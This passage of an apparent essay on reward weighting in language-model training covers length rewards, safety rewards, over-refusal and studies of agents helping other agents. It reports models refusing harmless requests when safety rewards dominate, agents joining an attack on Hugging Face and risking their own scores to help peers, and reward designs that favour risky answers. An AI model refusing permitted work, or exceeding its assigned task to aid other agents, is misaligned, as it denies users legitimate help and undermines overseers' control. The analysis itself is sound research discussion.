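With equal weights, both methods made the model's answers much shorter but reduced its accuracy on AIME. Accuracy fell less with GDPO than with GRPO, but this model was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two of the other four mathematics tests.

### When changing the weight changes little

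Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that staying short is much easier than answering correctly, so the model learns it first, whatever the weights.

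The experiment shows that a designer can halve a weight and get almost no response. A flat stretch like this doesn't prove that training ignored the weights. In Craft World, every weight between 1/90 and 1 also produced the same behaviour, and that behaviour was optimal.

The paper's remedy is to give the length reward only when the answer is correct. A short wrong answer originally received a reward of 1, the same as a long correct one, but received 0 after the change. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and changing the length weight had a steadier effect.

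Conditioning does not always force the model to maximise the more important reward first, as Liu and colleagues say it does. With both weights at 1, a model that answers briefly and is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of 1.2, while one that answers at length and is right 95% of the time has 0.95. Conditioning does limit the loss of accuracy, in the same way as the bonus in GUBS. If w is the weight on the length reward, an optimal model keeps at least 1/(1 + w) of the best achievable accuracy, which is 50% of it when w is 1 and 80% when w is 0.25.

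Another group had no success with GDPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training, summarises logs of four variants, none of which beat a baseline that made secondary rewards depend on correctness. According to the book, normalising every reward gave secondary ones too much influence and diluted the signal for correct answers. The evidence is thin, since one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory. But the book's advice to make secondary rewards conditional on correctness agrees with Liu and colleagues' own results.

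Dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for GRPO that the minimum noise in a training update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, if everything else stays the same. It doesn't analyse GDPO, but GDPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each reward, so the problem might arise separately for each one. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a normalisation based on how the rewards vary together. This normalisation can be combined with GDPO, though the paper doesn't claim that the combination always helps.

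### Safety rewards and refusals

Length is a convenient test case, but the social objective in a language model is usually harmlessness. A model can always avoid giving a harmful answer by refusing, so a large safety reward may teach it to refuse harmless requests too.

Suppose the reward gives S for a safe response and subtracts V for refusing a harmless request, and leave helpfulness aside. The model can't tell whether a certain kind of request is harmful, but a proportion p of such requests are. Refusing is always safe, so its expected reward is S − (1 − p)V. Answering is safe only when the request is harmless, so its expected reward is (1 − p)S. Refusing is better when

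p/(1 − p) > V/S

With S equal to V, the model should refuse when more than half of such requests are harmful. With S nine times as large, it should refuse when more than 10% are, even if that means turning away 89 harmless requests to stop 11 harmful ones. Many people would accept that rate for requests about weapons, but probably not for questions about cleaning products. If the model gets better at recognizing harmful requests, the problem shrinks even when the reward weights stay the same.

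*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a reward of this type for models that handle images and text, plus terms for helpfulness and for asking few clarifying questions. In early experiments with the safety and over-refusal weights about equal, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger. They also found that an efficiency reward borrowed from earlier work discouraged the model from asking questions about risky requests, where questions would have been most useful, so they gave that term a small weight.

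The swings may have been a learning problem. These observations don't show that equal weights made the wrong behaviour optimal. If the model could recognise harmful requests, equal weights would still favour refusing them and answering the others.

The clearest test would vary one reward's weight and hold everything else fixed. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) did this for conversations with several turns, setting the weight on helpfulness relative to safety at 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and infinity. Too large a weight made the model less safe and didn't reliably make it more helpful. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned to refuse first and then explain, and the extra weight disrupted that sequence. If so, changing a weight can damage a learned skill as well as shift the balance between safety and helpfulness.

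*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that existing safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, learns from competing rewards to reason through a risky request and still give a safe answer. It had the best balance between safety and refusals of the similarly sized open models in the comparison. But those models differ in much more than their reward weights, so the comparison can't show how much of the refusal problem comes from a heavy safety reward.

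OpenAI takes a different approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). An unsafe answer earns no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer, such as a flat refusal, earns little. A model can still earn a good reward on a risky request by offering a safe alternative.

This removes the incentive to refuse everything, but a model can still increase its expected reward by trading safety for helpfulness. If a safe answer earns its helpfulness score and an unsafe one earns nothing, an answer that scores 1 and has a 60% chance of being safe has an expected reward of 0.6, while one that is certain to be safe but scores 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5. As with the courier's two plans, a rule that ranks individual outcomes sensibly can still favour a risky policy.

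### What models give up for other agents

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, penalising harmful favours between agents also made the agents somewhat less willing to grant favours at all. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines whether models help other models without any added reward for it. The paper defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another being that may have welfare, for its own sake.

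The experiments tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings, each with one model in a position to help another. In the setting closest to the courier's problem, a model has queued computing jobs and just enough capacity to finish them before a deadline. A second agent arrives and can't make progress unless the first pauses or cancels some of its jobs. In other settings, a manager can comfort a subagent that has received abusive comments, a peer can interrupt its own work to help with a difficult proof, and a researcher has to design an experiment that might distress another model.

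Every model helped in at least some settings. Averaged over all seven, Claude showed apparent welfare regard 38% of the time, and the others between 27% and 32%. The order varied a good deal. Grok gave up places in the queue most readily but almost never comforted anyone, while Claude gave more comfort than material help. When designing experiments that put other models in impossible situations, Claude added a way for them to leave 29% of the time, GPT 18% and Gemini 2%. (All three researchers are at Anthropic, which develops Claude, or in its fellowship programme.)

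In one test, Claude monitored conversations and could step in when one agent abused another, but stepping in meant leaving other conversations unreviewed. In three of the six conversations tested, the number left unreviewed also affected whether Claude stepped in. In those three, it always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. Claude would behave this way if it applied an exchange rate between helping one agent and doing its assigned job.

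In a setting about sharing resources, the other agent's label also had a significant effect on how often Claude shared, but the actual model behind the label did not. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 51% of the time when the researchers labelled it as Claude Opus 4.8, and with Opus 15% of the time when they labelled it as GPT-5.5. Claude usually said that sharing with a supposed Claude was efficient, and that it refused others because it needed to focus on its own task.

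Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured apparent regard, and none of this shows that the models care about one another. A model might share a computer because it assumes that both agents serve the same organisation, because it has learned human manners, or because its training to be helpful carries over to other agents. It might avoid anything that resembles harm without considering whether the other model can suffer. A model's verbal explanation doesn't settle the question, because it may not describe what caused the behaviour. The researchers also had to assume that what is good for a person, such as kindness, is good for a model.

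The study doesn't vary any training reward, so it can't show that a social reward was too large. It is also unclear whether such a reward explains the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found that some agents joined the attack out of a general inclination to help their peers, and risked their own scores to test techniques for the others. That looks like a social objective overriding an assigned task. But the agents may have treated the whole group as themselves, and commentators have also suggested that they were following habits learned from training in groups. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to change the reward and keep the rest of the training the same.

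### What the companies' rules rank and what they weigh

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec. The version of October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives each instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. Root: fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set or change.
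3. Developer: instructions from a business that builds a product on the model.
4. User: requests from the person using that product.
5. Guideline: defaults, such as tone, that context alone can override.

When two instructions conflict, the one with higher authority prevails. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Third parties have no authority, so the model doesn't normally have to follow an instruction it reads on a web page. Rules against physical harm and illegal acts still protect third parties.

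This ranking applies to instructions and matters only when they conflict. It doesn't require the model to give up everything else to make a breach of a root rule slightly less likely, whereas the strict priorities made a swimmer walk ten kilometres to avoid a tiny risk.

Other parts of the Model Spec call for weighing goals against each other. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of side effects. An agent should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions proportionate to its objective and prefer steps it can undo, but balance this against finishing the task quickly and well. The document gives no numbers for that balance. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

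OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como* (2026), the update also made controlling side effects a user-level principle and gave clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. If that level still works as OpenAI described it in March, a user can explicitly accept a side effect that the model would otherwise avoid, as long as no higher rule forbids it, but a third party harmed by it has no such say.

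Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples give little guidance for hard cases, because several principles already lead to the same answer.

Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in a constitution, a written set of principles. Cassel and colleagues quote the January 2026 version, under which Claude should "maintain the core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans" when it deals with other AI systems. That line relies on Claude's judgement and doesn't specify how much weight to give another agent's interests relative to the assigned task, or how to rank developers, users and third parties when they conflict.

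OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't reveal the weights used in training. OpenAI calls it an interface and says it doesn't describe every detail of how the company produces the behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the October version. OpenAI says a model may depart from the rules because training lags behind an update, accidentally teaches something inconsistent or misses unusual cases, or because the model generalises in ways nobody intended. A badly chosen weight could contribute to some of these failures, but an observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether it did.
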